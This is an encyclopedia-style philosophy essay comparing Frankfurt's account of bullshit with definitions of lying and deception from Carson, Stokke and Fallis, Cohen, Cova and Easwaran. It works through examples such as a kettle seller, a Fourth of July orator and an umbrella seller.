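# Bullshit and indifference to truth under intention-based definitions of deception

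## Lying, deceiving and Frankfurt's account of bullshit

In philosophy, bullshit is a semi-technical term for speech produced without concern for whether it is true. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the word this sense in his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*, and most later work on the subject starts there. Suppose a seller in a kitchen shop tells all customers that whatever they have picked up is excellent. The seller has not tried the good kettle or the bad one, and has no reason to, since praising either helps sell it. A customer who buys the bad kettle and later learns how the seller talks will probably feel cheated. The seller may not have lied, however, because the seller never believed that the kettle was bad. Whether the seller deceived the customer depends on what deception requires, and philosophers disagree about that.

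### Lying

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition: to lie is to make a statement to another person that one believes to be false, intending that the person believe it to be true. On this definition, a lie need not be false or be believed, though people often associate both with lying. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, the prisoner Pablo Ibbieta tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, though he thinks the comrade is with his cousins. The comrade happens to be in the cemetery, and the guards arrest him there. Ibbieta lied on this definition, even though his statement turned out to be true. Similarly, someone who has homework and says "I didn't get any homework today" has lied even if the hearer does not believe it.

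Several philosophers deny that lying requires an intention to deceive. Thomas Carson imagines a college dean accusing a student who has cheated. The student knows that the dean never punishes anyone who does not confess, and so says "I did not cheat" without caring whether the dean believes it. Carson calls this a lie, though the student is not trying to deceive anyone. Roy Sorensen, Don Fallis and Andreas Stokke agree that such lies exist. They define lying as asserting what one believes to be false, and so need to explain what asserting is. For Stokke, it is saying something and thereby proposing that everyone in the conversation take it as given. Critics reply that the student either does intend to deceive or asserts nothing. Fallis's *Lying and Deception* (2010) also considers a fallback for the traditional view, which is that even if some lies involve no intention to deceive, the old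 definition might still capture the sort of lie that philosophers mostly care about.

This dispute does not affect the seller who has no opinion about the kettle, since both versions require a liar to believe the statement is false. A minority would relax that requirement too. Carson allows that it may be enough that the speaker does not believe the statement is true, and Seana Shiffrin holds that people who are agnostic about what they flatly assert are lying. On that view the seller is a liar. Stokke and Fallis (2025), in *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars*, note the minority view but keep the stricter condition, as Frankfurt did. A good reason to keep it is that otherwise the word "lying" no longer distinguishes the seller who knows the kettle is bad from the seller who has never thought about it, and that is roughly the distinction Frankfurt wanted a second word to mark.

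### Deceiving

Deceiving, unlike lying, requires that someone end up with a false belief. It does not require a false statement, or any statement. Kant's example is a person who packs a bag as though for a holiday, in order to catch a thief. A true statement can also deceive. John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week, and Mary answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. He has, but Mary was on a date with him the night before.

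The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Bas van Fraassen challenges the last clause with a case in which Michael has no belief about the condition of a bridge but convinces Gertrude that it is safe, when it is in fact dangerous. It seems natural to say that Michael deceived her. Annette Barnes raises the same problem with another case. A shy rabbit lives in Evelyn's garden, and Alyce puts a fake rabbit there to make sure that Evelyn will think she is seeing a rabbit, whether or not the real one appears. Evelyn sees the fake and telephones Alyce to report a rabbit. Alyce has deceived Evelyn, even though she cannot tell whether the report is true, because Evelyn might be looking at the real animal.

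Carson's definition allows both cases to count as deception. It says that one person deceives another by intentionally causing them to believe something false that the deceiver *does not believe to be true*. This condition is weaker than believing the claim false, because a person may have no opinion about it. The traditional definition covers only deceivers who disbelieve the claim, whereas Carson's also covers those with no opinion. The encyclopedia entry does not regard the bridge and rabbit cases as decisive, and someone could insist that Michael was merely reckless. But that reply makes it true by definition that no one can deceive about a matter on which they have no view, and it would be odd if Michael could avoid deceiving Gertrude by deliberately not looking at the bridge.

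The table below shows how the definitions apply to the seller, assuming that the kettle is bad, that the seller calls it excellent intending the customer to believe it, and that the customer does believe it.

| What the seller thinks of the kettle | Lies (traditional definition) | Lies (if lack of belief is enough) | Deceives (Carson's definition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is excellent | No | No | No |
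| No opinion | No | Yes | Yes |
| It is bad | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the kettle is the good one instead of the bad one, every "yes" in the last column becomes "no", because the customer now has a true belief about the kettle, even though the seller used the same words in the same frame of mind. The answers also depend heavily on the supposition about intention. The seller wants a sale, and may intend the customer's belief as a step towards it, or may just make encouraging noises and let the customer believe whatever they like. None of these definitions explains how to tell these two cases apart.

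### The orator and the run-over dog

Frankfurt's essay first appeared in the literary journal *Raritan*. Princeton University Press republished it as a book in 2005 and again in 2025, and Prusak (2025), in *The Ethics of Deception*, reports that it has sold more than a million copies. The essay is a serious but tentative conceptual analysis. Frankfurt warns at the outset that people use the word "bullshit" loosely, often simply as a term of abuse, and that any set of necessary and sufficient conditions for it will be somewhat arbitrary.

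Frankfurt begins with "humbug", a politer word than "bullshit". The philosopher Max Black had defined humbug as "deceptive misrepresentation, short of lying", of the speaker's own state of mind, most typically through pretentious talk or behaviour. Frankfurt examines this definition phrase by phrase. He treats pretentiousness as a common motive for bullshit but not part of its essence. He spends longer on how people misrepresent their own minds. Someone who falsely claims to have twenty dollars in their pocket misrepresents what is in the pocket and also conveys that they believe the claim. A victim who falls for it acquires two false beliefs, one about the pocket and one about what the liar believes. But the liar made no statement about their own beliefs, so in that respect the deception stops short of a lie. Frankfurt reads Black as defining humbug as talk whose main purpose is to create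 a false impression of what is going on in the speaker's mind.

Frankfurt's example is a Fourth of July orator who speaks bombastically of a blessed country and its divinely guided Founding Fathers. Frankfurt says the orator is not lying, because he does not intend to give the audience beliefs about American history that he thinks are false. He does not much care what they believe about it. He wants them to think of *him* as a patriot with deep feelings about the nation's origins and a proper humility before God.

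Black's definition fits the orator well, but Frankfurt thinks it misses what is essential to bullshit, which he illustrates with an anecdote about Ludwig Wittgenstein. Fania Pascal, who knew Wittgenstein in Cambridge in the 1930s, was in a nursing home after an operation on her tonsils. When he visited, she croaked that she felt just like a dog that had been run over. Wittgenstein was disgusted and told her that she did not know what a run-over dog feels like. Frankfurt finds the story hard to believe and wonders whether it was a joke that misfired, but he takes it at face value for the sake of argument. On his reading, Wittgenstein objected because Pascal described how things were without trying to get the description right. She was not lying, because she did feel bad, though she would have been lying had she felt fine. Nor had she made a careless mistake. Frankfurt calls her "indifference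 to how things really are" the essence of bullshit.

Bullshit can therefore be true. Frankfurt compares it to a counterfeit, which may be an exact copy of the real thing but is still defective because of how someone made it. Similarly, the seller's praise of the good kettle is true but still bullshit. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argues in *Further into Bullshit* that this commits Frankfurt to the view that speaking with a bullshitting intention is both necessary and sufficient for producing bullshit, regardless of the merit of what is said.

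### Two claims in one account

So far, Frankfurt has described the bullshitter by what he lacks, a concern with truth. What this lack consists in is disputed, and Stokke and Fallis have defended more than one answer. Later in the essay, Frankfurt adds a claim about what the bullshitter does. The bullshitter may not want to mislead anyone about the facts, or about what he takes the facts to be. But, Frankfurt writes, "What he does necessarily attempt to deceive us about is his enterprise." His enterprise is what he is really trying to do by speaking, such as selling or impressing while seeming to inform. Liars also hide something about themselves, since they do not want the hearer to know that they are steering him away from the truth, but what the bullshitter hides is that truth and falsity are of no central interest to him.

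The second claim is much stronger than the first, because an attempt to deceive requires an intention, while a person can fail to care about truth without any plan. Philosophers writing about chatbots later called indifferent speech "soft" bullshit when the speaker has no intention to mislead people about the agenda behind it, and "hard" bullshit when the speaker does. Frankfurt's 1986 essay treats the two claims as parts of one account, but many of his readers kept only the first. Harris (2023), in *The Wrong of Bullshit*, reviewed a 2006 collection of essays on bullshit and found that eight of the ten contributors who invoked Frankfurt's account had misconstrued it, most often by forgetting that it involves more than indifference.

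They had some excuse, because Frankfurt's own examples do not fit both claims. For example, if Pascal's remark is bullshit, it is because she made it mindlessly, and Harris points out that people cannot try to hide an indifference they are unaware of. She was trying to be colourful, or perhaps to cheer herself up. Frankfurt never says he agrees with Wittgenstein that her remark is bullshit, but he draws his statement of the essence of bullshit directly from this example, which involves no concealed enterprise.

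In a bull session, friends try out opinions about religion, politics or sex to see how it feels to say them. What they say is to some degree unconstrained by a concern with truth, so by the negative claim it should come close to bullshit. Frankfurt says it is not bullshit, because nobody in a bull session pretends to be saying what they believe. The absence of pretence is decisive here, although it seems to make no difference in Pascal's case.

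It may be possible to reconcile the two examples without crediting Pascal with a secret plan. In the nursing home, Wittgenstein took her to be describing how she felt, an activity in which speakers are expected to care about truth. Participants in a bull session have more or less agreed to suspend that expectation. So perhaps bullshit requires both indifference to truth and a setting in which the audience reasonably expects the speaker to care about it. Harris also finds such a condition in Frankfurt and uses it to explain why a novelist is not bullshitting. But this condition does not make an attempt to deceive necessary for bullshit, because a speaker can disappoint an expectation without trying to exploit it.

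Frankfurt's Fourth of July orator is the best case for the positive claim, since he seems to be talking about the Founders while he is really advertising himself. But even here there is less deception than there seems to be. Frankfurt says that the orator wants people to think him a patriot, but never says that he isn't one. If he is, he gives an accurate impression of his convictions and can deceive the audience only about the purpose of the speech, and many people at a Fourth of July celebration will have a fair idea of that purpose.

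Someone can also mislead people about the enterprise they are engaged in without being indifferent to the truth. Frankfurt says that advertising, public relations and politics contain some of the most indisputable examples of bullshit, produced by craftsmen who use polls and psychological tests to get every word right. Quassim Cassam objects, in the Dublin Review of Books' *When is bullshit real bullshit?* (2026), that an advertiser who leaves out a product's poor safety record is hardly indifferent to the facts, since the advertiser cares about them enough to conceal them. Frankfurt can partly answer this, because he allows that bullshitters attend to facts that bear on getting away with what they say. But he also says that the bullshitter intends neither to report the truth nor to conceal it. An advertiser who leaves out the safety record because it is bad, and would have printed it had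 it been good, is concealing the truth, so Cassam seems to be right on this point. That advertiser misleads people about the enterprise, since the advertisement passes for honest information, but is not indifferent to the truth.

Reitsma (2025), in *Bullshitting as Deceptive Insinuation*, proposes dropping the requirement of indifference and treating bullshitting as deceiving by insinuation, whereas lying deceives by explicit assertion. This account has the advantage of counting Cassam's advertiser as a bullshitter, but it makes bullshit a kind of deception by definition and leaves out the seller who says outright that the kettle is excellent while having no idea whether it is. For such a seller, Frankfurt's negative claim is more useful. Reitsma also doubts that the deception in bullshit must concern the speaker, since people can bullshit about how accomplished their children are or whether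 a policy proposal is serious.

Frankfurt's later statements, which Harris compares, relate the two claims differently. When Frankfurt restated his view in 2002, he described the variety of bullshit that interested him as a lack of concern with truth and did not mention hiding it. In his 2006 book *On Truth*, he emphasized the hiding and added that the bullshitter hides the indifference *in order to manipulate* the audience. Whether a speaker is a bullshitter "in Frankfurt's sense" therefore depends on which version is meant. The seller is a clear case of the 2002 version. To fit the other two versions, the seller must also be trying to appear to be someone whose praise depends on the kettle's merits. That attempt can succeed whether the kettle is good or bad. If the kettle is good, the customer ends up with a true belief about it and a false one about the seller.

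### The advertiser who knows

Frankfurt's 2002 restatement was part of a reply to Cohen, which the 2025 edition of the book reprints as a postscript. Cohen had complained that Frankfurt looked only at the bullshitter's state of mind. He argued that another kind of bullshit is found in the text itself, in academic prose so obscure that no one could make it clear, and that even a sincere author can produce it. According to Prospect's *It's all bullshit* (2025), Frankfurt answered that Cohen had never said what counts as clear.

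In a passage from the same reply that Stokke and Fallis quote, Frankfurt makes a concession that matters more for the relation between bullshit and lying. He presumes that advertisers generally decide what to say without caring what the truth is, so what they say is bullshit. But some also happen to know unwelcome truths about the product. When such an advertiser chooses to convey something he knows to be false, he ends up "not merely bullshitting but telling lies as well".

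Frankfurt's 1986 essay reads as though a statement could not be both a lie and bullshit. It calls bullshit "short of lying" and says that Pascal's statement rests neither on a belief that it is true nor on a belief that it is false. Readers can easily conclude that a bullshitter has no belief on the matter. Frankfurt's later concession that a statement can be both separates having no opinion from not caring, which the Pascal example had combined. A seller may know that a kettle leaks and still call it excellent, for the same reason the seller would have praised a good kettle. The statement is a lie because the seller knows it is false, provided that the seller also intends the customer to believe it or that lying requires no such intention. It is also bullshit because that knowledge played no part in the seller's decision to speak.

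The same distinction helps with a problem that Reitsma raises. Frankfurt says that lying requires the speaker to think he knows the truth, while bullshit "requires no such conviction". He also says that indifference to the truth is the essence of bullshit. Reitsma takes these remarks to be inconsistent, because the first makes indifference optional and the second makes it compulsory. But the first remark only makes a *belief* about the truth of one's statement optional. Frankfurt can consistently hold that bullshitters may or may not have such a belief but must be indifferent to the truth either way, although he could have put this more clearly.

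How far lying and bullshit overlap depends on the definition of lying. In Stokke and Fallis's version of the Fourth of July example, the orator tells the story of George Washington and the cherry tree even though extensive biographical research has convinced her that it is false. She does not care whether the crowd believes it, as long as they think her patriotic. Stokke and Fallis hold that she is bullshitting and also lying, because she asserts what she believes to be false. On the traditional definition she is not lying, because she does not intend anyone to believe the story. This verdict agrees with Frankfurt's 1986 remark that his own orator would be lying only if the orator meant to produce beliefs he thought false. An advertiser who calls a product safe while knowing that it is not, however, will usually want people to believe the claim, because they are then more likely to buy the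 product. In that case the advertiser is lying on both definitions.

### A greater enemy of the truth

Frankfurt claims that "bullshit is a greater enemy of the truth than lies are". To invent a lie, a person must think they know the truth, and to invent a good one they must fit the falsehood in among the surrounding facts, so liars pay attention to how things are. Frankfurt compares liars and honest speakers to players on opposite sides of the same game. For most people, the falsity of a statement is some reason not to make it, while for the rare person whom Augustine regarded as a real liar, who lies for the love of it, falsity is a reason in favour. For the bullshitter it is no reason either way. Frankfurt adds that people who habitually say whatever suits them may lose the habit of attending to how things are, an effect that lying does not have, or not to the same degree.

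Reitsma objects that the prediction depends on confusing two sorts of indifference. Suppose Edwina works on a television advertisement for a weight-loss pill. She has never asked herself whether the pill is safe or effective. Reitsma calls her indifference local because it concerns the pill. She may still be scrupulous about baseball statistics or constitutional law. Frankfurt's argument requires something global, a general decay of the ability to tell true from false, and Edwina's job counteracts that. To write a persuasive advertisement, she has to find out correctly what people fear and what they will believe, so someone who had stopped attending to reality would be bad at bullshitting.

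This seems a strong objection to the argument from habit. Frankfurt offers no evidence that bullshitters become worse at recognising the truth, and it is at least as plausible that successful professionals become better at it. The objection is weaker against the comparison between how a lie and a piece of bullshit affect the hearer. A customer who discovers that a seller always says the opposite of what he thinks about kettles can work out what he thinks, but a customer learns nothing about any kettle from a seller known to praise them all. Few liars are so consistent, however, and one who lies about a single kettle and is honest about the rest may do a trusting customer more harm than a seller whose praise everyone has learned to ignore.

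## What it means to be indifferent to truth

Frankfurt's "indifference to how things really are" leaves open what the speaker does not care about. The speaker might not care whether the words are true, whether the audience believes them, whether they answer the question asked, or whether there is any evidence for them. A speaker can care about some of these and not others, and philosophers have built rival definitions on each. Zubia Landa (2025), in *On bullshit and lies*, finds that they have not yet reached a consensus and proposes another definition. On her account, liars have to take responsibility for what they say, whereas bullshitters are indifferent to that responsibility.

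### Bullshitters who are careful with the truth

If bullshit is indifference to the truth of one's words, then a person who takes care to say only true things cannot be bullshitting. Thomas Carson, who proposed the broader definition of deceiving, argued in 2016 that such a person can be. His counterexample is a politician who opposes abortion but does not want to lose voters who support it. When asked whether she would nominate Supreme Court justices who support *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that recognised a right to abortion, she replies that many factors matter in choosing a justice, that the Court is a pillar of democracy, and that she would pick someone with an outstanding legal mind who follows the Constitution as written. She cares about accuracy because she does not want to be caught saying something false on television. Cova (2024), in *What's Wrong with Bullshit*, quotes her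 answer and agrees with Carson that it is bullshit.

Some philosophers do not regard evasive answers as bullshit, but Cova gives examples that involve no evasion. One is a joke by the comedian Sebastian Marx about a French restaurant whose menu describes fish and potatoes as a "tasty fisherman's hodgepodge on a bed of finely crushed puree". The menu's writer chose the name to fit the food and would not have used it for venison. The same is true of CVs. A student who spent two months typing survey answers into a spreadsheet claims to have been responsible for "data management, integration and integrity" at a professor's laboratory. The student has made sure that this is true in some sense, to avoid being accused of lying.

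Frankfurt's defenders could reply that these people are indifferent to the truth of what they *imply*. Briciu (2021), in *Bullshit, trust, and evidence*, distinguishes this broad kind of indifference from a narrow kind that concerns only what the speaker strictly says. Suppose Ann asks Bea whether Smith has a girlfriend. Bea has no idea, but she wants to seem well informed and knows that Smith travels a lot, so she answers that he has been visiting New York often. This is true, but it implies that Smith has a girlfriend there, and Bea does not care whether he does. Her answer seems to be bullshit, but it counts as bullshit only on the broad reading. The menu is harder to explain this way. Cova points out that the dish's name would still be bullshit if the writer were deliberately making the dish sound better than it is, and such a writer would not be indifferent to whether that impression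 was accurate. It is also doubtful that a fancy name implies anything more definite than general quality.

Another possible reply is that the menu writer cares about accuracy only because customers complain, and that bullshitters are people who do not care about the truth of their statements *for its own sake*. Cova argues that this definition would include far too many people. A student in an exam gives correct answers but cares more about the grade than about the truth. A scientist who wants a Nobel Prize checks the evidence carefully because only a true theory will win it. It would be strange to say that either is bullshitting, since both want the truth, even if only as a means to something else. Cova also mentions a Young Earth creationist student who gives the answers the biology teacher expects without believing them. This example is less convincing, because the student needs the answers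 only to be what the teacher wants, whether or not they are true.

The proposed repair also turns nearly all lies into bullshit. People seldom lie because they value falsehood for its own sake, and liars do not value the truth of what they say for its own sake either. Cova counts this against the repair, since Frankfurt wanted to separate lying from bullshitting. But Don Fallis had accepted the same conclusion in 2015, so pointing it out does not settle the matter.

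### Four people who say what they believe is false

Stokke and Fallis discuss four cases that make the disagreement more precise. Ben invites Jerry to dinner. Jerry is free that evening but would rather stay home and watch television, so he tells Ben that he is having dinner with his mother. Some children tell a visitor that the library is "two blocks that way", knowing that it is not, just for fun. The Fourth of July orator tells the cherry-tree story, which she believes is false, to look patriotic. Louise wants to sell Tom an umbrella and knows that he is going to Chicago, so she tells him that it is always raining there at that time of year, though she believes the opposite.

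All four assert something they believe to be false, which is enough for lying on the definition Stokke and Fallis use. Jerry and Louise each want someone to believe a particular proposition, which happens to be false, because the belief will get them something else. Stokke and Fallis call such lies ordinary. The children are what Augustine called real liars, because they want the visitor to believe something false, and any wrong direction would do. Someone who plants a falsehood on an adversary to discredit them has a further motive, but probably belongs with the children because the plan works only if the claim is false. The orator does not care whether anyone believes her story.

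Most philosophers who write about bullshit would say that the orator is bullshitting and that Jerry and the children are not. Louise's case is harder. Like Jerry, she wants her hearer to believe her, but she also resembles the orator, because the actual weather in Chicago seems to have nothing to do with why she talks about it. Someone may therefore feel that Louise is bullshitting but Jerry is not, and would need to find a difference between them that justifies this judgment.

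If bullshitting is not caring about truth for its own sake, Jerry and Louise are both bullshitting. Jerry wants to get out of dinner without upsetting Ben, Louise wants money, and neither values the truth for itself. A defender of this view can try to explain away the feeling that they differ. Sparing a friend's feelings is a nicer motive than profit, and perhaps people mistake this moral difference for a difference in how Jerry and Louise treat the truth. That is possible, but an account that did not need this explanation would be better, particularly since this view already has trouble with the exam student.

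### From the speaker to the text

Briciu thinks that bullshitters neglect evidence rather than truth. In an example he takes from Stokke, Lisa and two friends are planning a fishing trip to Lake Mountain View, and one of them hopes that the fishing will be good. Lisa has no idea what it is like, but she is caught up in the excitement and exclaims that it is outstanding. Briciu says that she is indifferent to whether she has any evidence, not to the truth. He also gives the example of people who sincerely repeat pseudoscience, such as a parent who reads on the internet that vaccines cause autism and tells others. These people have not adopted an attitude of indifference to anything, so Briciu prefers to call the fault carelessness.

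Cova objects to definitions of this sort with the case of John, who trusts television documentaries and repeats what he hears in them. John is spouting bullshit if he repeats a documentary's claim that homeopathy can cure cancer, but it seems odd to say so if the claim he repeats is that homeopathy does not work, though he has been just as careless. Frankfurt allows bullshit to be true, so one could insist that John is bullshitting both times. But most people acquire and pass on most of their beliefs much as John does, so the definition would then count nearly all conversation as bullshit and would not be very useful.

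Examples like John's suggest that the difference lies in what people say rather than how they came to say it. In *Deeper into Bullshit*, Cohen proposes such an account for one kind of bullshit. He first collected examples from academic writing as objections to Frankfurt, then decided that he and Frankfurt were interested in different things. The Oxford English Dictionary lists "nonsense, rubbish" as one sense of the word and trivial or insincere talk as another. Frankfurt was analysing something close to insincere talk, while Cohen is concerned with nonsense, especially text that is *unclarifiably unclear*. Such text can't be made clear without becoming unrecognisable as a version of the original.

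Sincere authors can produce this kind of bullshit, so showing that Hegel cared about the truth would not defend him. His defenders have to show that what he wrote makes sense. Cohen gives a sufficient condition for unclarity: a text is unclear if adding or removing a "not" makes it no more and no less plausible. Briciu objects that only outright nonsense meets this condition. That would be a serious objection to a definition, but Cohen says that the condition does not cover all cases. Good poetry is a harder problem for him, because it may also be impossible to clarify. He exempts it by adding that bullshit must lack the power to suggest worthwhile thoughts. This makes his account depend on what readers find suggestive, but it still does not depend on the author's intentions.

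All four test statements are clear. Inserting "not" into "it is always raining in Chicago", for example, makes it much more plausible. So none of the four is bullshit of the kind that interests Cohen. This is hardly a criticism, since he does not offer his account as a rival analysis of insincere speech, but it means his account does not help us decide whether Louise is more like Jerry or the orator.

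Cova has a more ambitious account of the text. A claim is bullshit if it appears, or if someone presents it, as an interesting contribution to some inquiry, but a minimally competent inquirer who looked more closely would find it much less interesting. It may turn out to be meaningless, obviously false, trivial, impossible to support with evidence or beside the point. Such an inquirer need not be a specialist, but must understand the terms, reason adequately and be willing to look up easily available information. A scientist's bold hypothesis is therefore not bullshit just because a colleague refutes it after years of work. On this account, the menu and the CV do count as bullshit, because they make something ordinary sound impressive. So do the computer-generated random sentences that psychologists use to study why people find empty statements profound, even though these sentences have no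 speaker who could be indifferent to truth.

On this account a lie is bullshit only if it purports to convey something important or interesting, and most liars prefer not to attract attention. Cova's example is a cheating husband, who would do better to say that he had lunch with Bob from accounting than with Barack Obama. Jerry's dinner with his mother is a similarly dull excuse and is not bullshit. Louise's claim about Chicago is probably bullshit, because it would be striking news to a traveller and anyone could check it in a minute. The cherry-tree story is probably bullshit too. The children's directions are harder to classify, because they matter a good deal to the visitor but are not at all impressive.

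These verdicts concern statements. Cova defines bullshitting separately, because a person can bullshit without producing any bullshit. For example, a public figure who has never cared about morality might condemn wrongdoing only to look good. Every statement could be correct, but the speaker would still be bullshitting the audience. According to Cova, people bullshit when they care more about the general impression they make than about which propositions the audience accepts, and know that they have given no good reason for that impression. The second condition excludes a job applicant who wants to impress and has the achievements to justify it. The orator probably meets both conditions, because a story she disbelieves is a poor reason to think her a patriot. Jerry, the children and Louise all want somebody to accept a definite proposition, so none of them is bullshitting. Louise's statement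 may therefore be bullshit although she is not bullshitting. This position is coherent, but it implies that what is wrong with her statement is that it is striking and easy to refute. If she had invented a dull and plausible story about drizzle, her statement would not have been bullshit, even though her attitude to the truth would have been the same.

### Indifference to the question

In 2017 Stokke and Fallis suggested that bullshitters are indifferent to *inquiry*, the cooperative project of finding out how things are by talking. They borrowed from linguistics the idea that at any point in a conversation there are questions under discussion, such as when the bus leaves or how cold it is outside. On their definition, which Cova quotes, a person bullshits about such a question by contributing an answer without being concerned to give either one that the evidence suggests is true or one that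 it suggests is false. In *Bullshit Questions*, Whitcomb says more simply that bullshitters try to add something to what everyone in the conversation accepts, without caring whether it truly answers the question.

This deals with Carson's politician, whose accuracy about the Supreme Court has nothing to do with whether she answers the question put to her. It also covers what a speaker implies. Whitcomb's example is a teacher who hears someone call Billy a good philosophy student, pauses for a long time, and then praises his penmanship. The remark may be true, and the teacher may care that it is. But it implies that Billy is bad at philosophy, and if the teacher does not care whether he is, the remark is still bullshit.

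On this account, the orator is bullshitting because she is not trying to settle any question about Washington. She wants to look like a patriot, and any other statement that achieved this would do. The children do care about the question, since they want a false answer to it. Jerry and Louise are harder cases, because neither wants a false answer as such. Stokke and Fallis respond that the sentence "Louise wants to answer the question with something she believes to be false" is ambiguous. It is false if it means that she wants her answer to be false, whatever it is, but true if it means that she wants to give a particular answer, which she believes to be false. She has opened a small inquiry into the weather and is trying to get it to a particular answer. On this view, neither she nor Jerry is bullshitting, and most ordinary lies are not bullshit.

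This defence gives too much weight to what the speaker happens to believe. The kettle seller praises every kettle, and we can assume that the seller intends the customer to believe the praise. A seller who knows that the kettle is bad wants the customer to accept a particular answer that the seller believes to be false, and so is an ordinary liar like Louise. If the seller has no opinion about the kettle, there is no such answer, and the seller is a bullshitter. Yet the seller may be equally unconcerned with the truth in both cases. Frankfurt later conceded that an advertiser can lie and bullshit at once, which presupposes that people can know the facts without caring about them.

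Cova also objects that the 2017 account leaves out menus and CVs, because the people who write them answer the questions they are supposed to answer and want the answers to be true in some sense. He thinks the account also includes people it should not. A philosophy student knows that other specialists reject the teacher's interpretation of some great philosopher, but does not care who is right and writes what the teacher wants to read in an exam. Bob, whose illness gives him good days and bad days, is tired of people asking how he is and now always answers "fine" without thinking. Cova finds it strange to call either of them a bullshitter. Stokke and Fallis could reply that an exam is not a real inquiry, because the teacher is not trying to find anything out. But according to Cova, they would then have to give up another of Carson's examples, also about a student, which they want to count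 as bullshit. Many people would probably accept that Bob's "fine" is a very mild form of bullshit, so he is not much of a counterexample.

### Not aiming to be believed

Easwaran (2023), in *Bullshit activities*, suspects that Frankfurt failed to distinguish two kinds of indifference, one to whether a statement is true and the other to whether the audience comes to believe it. Easwaran's definition of bullshitting allows for both, since it includes anyone who makes a statement and is neither honest nor lying. Honest speakers believe what they say, and their main aim is for the hearer to believe it by trusting them. Liars have the same aim but believe that what they say is false.

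This leaves two ways to bullshit. A speaker may have a primary goal that does not depend on whether the hearer believes the statement. Easwaran's main example is the orator. Another, from the philosopher John Searle, is an American soldier captured by Italian troops in the Second World War. He recites a half-remembered line of German poetry in a gruff voice, hoping that they know no German and will take him for a German officer. Alternatively, a speaker may want the hearer to believe the statement but have no belief about whether it is true. Easwaran's example is a party supporter who likes the party's health policy and assures an undecided voter that its housing policy will make homes more affordable, with no idea whether it will. The kettle seller with no opinion also bullshits in this second way if the seller is trying to convince the customer.

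Jerry, the children and Louise all believe that what they say is false and want someone to believe it, so on Easwaran's account they are lying and not bullshitting. The orator is bullshitting and therefore not lying, since the categories exclude each other. This last verdict contradicts Stokke and Fallis, but Easwaran claims only to offer a useful classification, not to capture exactly how people use the words.

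Louise does not count as a bullshitter under the definition, even though her primary goal may seem to be the sale. The definition requires only that the primary goal *involve* the hearer's belief, and her plan depends on Tom believing her. If wanting the belief as a means were not enough, Jerry would be a bullshitter too. Easwaran is willing to treat bullshit as a matter of degree. On that view, a statement is more of a lie the more the speaker aims to be believed, and more bullshit the more some other aim takes over. But Jerry and Louise both want the belief entirely for the sake of something else, so there is no reason to think their degrees would differ.

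This account handles the counterexamples to Frankfurt better than most accounts do. Carson's politician mainly wants to get past the question, and the menu writer mainly wants to impress, so both are bullshitting even if what they say is accurate. Easwaran says that even correct jargon is bullshit if the speaker uses it primarily to intimidate or impress an audience that cannot follow it. He could also account for the exam student, even though no student expects to convince an examiner on trust, because he applies the definition to speech acts other than statements, each with its own characteristic intention. He suggests that mathematical writing may be one such act, since readers are supposed to believe the result because they have followed the proof, and he could similarly treat an exam answer as a display of knowledge. Someone who accepts a software licence without reading it makes a bullshit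 promise, because they have formed no intention to keep or break its terms. Whitcomb extends the idea to questions, with the example of a weary lawyer who asks all new clients whether they are innocent but no longer cares whether the answers are true.

### Saying it anyway, for the same reasons

None of these accounts of the speaker separates Louise from Jerry. In their 2025 paper Stokke and Fallis propose one that might, and in doing so they call into question their own earlier view that Louise is not bullshitting. The idea is that bullshitters fail to be guided by the truth, because their reasons for saying something do not depend on whether they believe it. A speaker S who says p is not guided by the truth if both of these conditions hold for the same reasons R:

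- If S believed p to be true, S would say p for reasons R.
- If S believed p to be false, S would say p for reasons R.

To apply this, we compare situations as close as possible to the actual one, some in which the speaker believes p and others in which she disbelieves it. To count as indifferent, she must say the same thing in all of them, for the same reasons. An orator who believes the cherry-tree story is still bullshitting if she would have told it for the same patriotic effect had she thought it false. The verdict on the kettle seller is also the same whether the seller thinks the kettle is good, thinks it is bad or has never thought about it. This removes the main difficulty with the 2017 account.

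The children do not meet the first condition, because they would have pointed somewhere else if they had believed that the library was two blocks that way. Jerry's case shows why the conditions mention reasons. He would tell Ben that he was having dinner with his mother whether or not it was true, so a test based only on his words would classify him as indifferent to the truth. But Stokke and Fallis argue that his reasons would be different. He actually says it to avoid the invitation without hurting Ben, whereas if it were true, he would say it because it was true. Louise would say that it is always raining in Chicago in order to sell the umbrella, whatever she believed about the weather. She is therefore bullshitting as well as lying, while Jerry is only lying.

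The two cases differ in how the subject of the lie relates to the need for it. Jerry would have no reason to invent an engagement if he had a real one. Louise's wish to make a sale does not depend on the weather in Chicago.

An obvious objection is that Louise might be just like Jerry. If she had believed that it was always raining, she might have told Tom so because it was true, and been pleased that it also helped her sell an umbrella. Stokke and Fallis reply that she would still not have been trying to inform Tom about the weather. Even if she believed what she said, one could fairly rebuke her for saying it only to sell the umbrella. But if Jerry really was having dinner with his mother, it would sound very odd to tell him that he was only saying so to get out of the invitation. Someone who rebuked him because he would have lied if necessary would be accusing him of being a potential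 liar, not a bullshitter.

The reply works only if Louise has the state of mind that Stokke and Fallis assume, and they acknowledge the assumption. In the story, she invents the rain to make a sale, but we don't learn what she would have been thinking had the rain been real. She might have been glad to give a customer useful advice and have resorted to invention only because she had none to give, in which case she is in the same position as Jerry. Jerry's case is just as open. Stokke and Fallis grant in a note that if his overriding aim is to avoid dinner at Ben's house, he is arguably bullshitting too. That reading is not far-fetched, since he would rather watch television than go. The test therefore shows only what would have to be true of Louise and Jerry for her to be a bullshitter and him not to be.

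A more serious difficulty is that the verdict can depend on how we describe a reason. Stokke and Fallis admit that people rarely say something only because it is true, since they usually also want to persuade, comfort or advise. They therefore require only that a truthful speaker's reasons for saying something differ in some way depending on whether the speaker believes or disbelieves it. But if we describe Jerry's reason broadly, as explaining to Ben why he is not coming, he has it in both situations. If we describe Louise's reason narrowly, as selling the umbrella by means of a true statement in one situation and a false one in the other, her reasons differ. To get the intended verdicts, we need a principled way to choose the right description, and the paper does not provide one. This may be one reason Stokke and Fallis present the view so tentatively.

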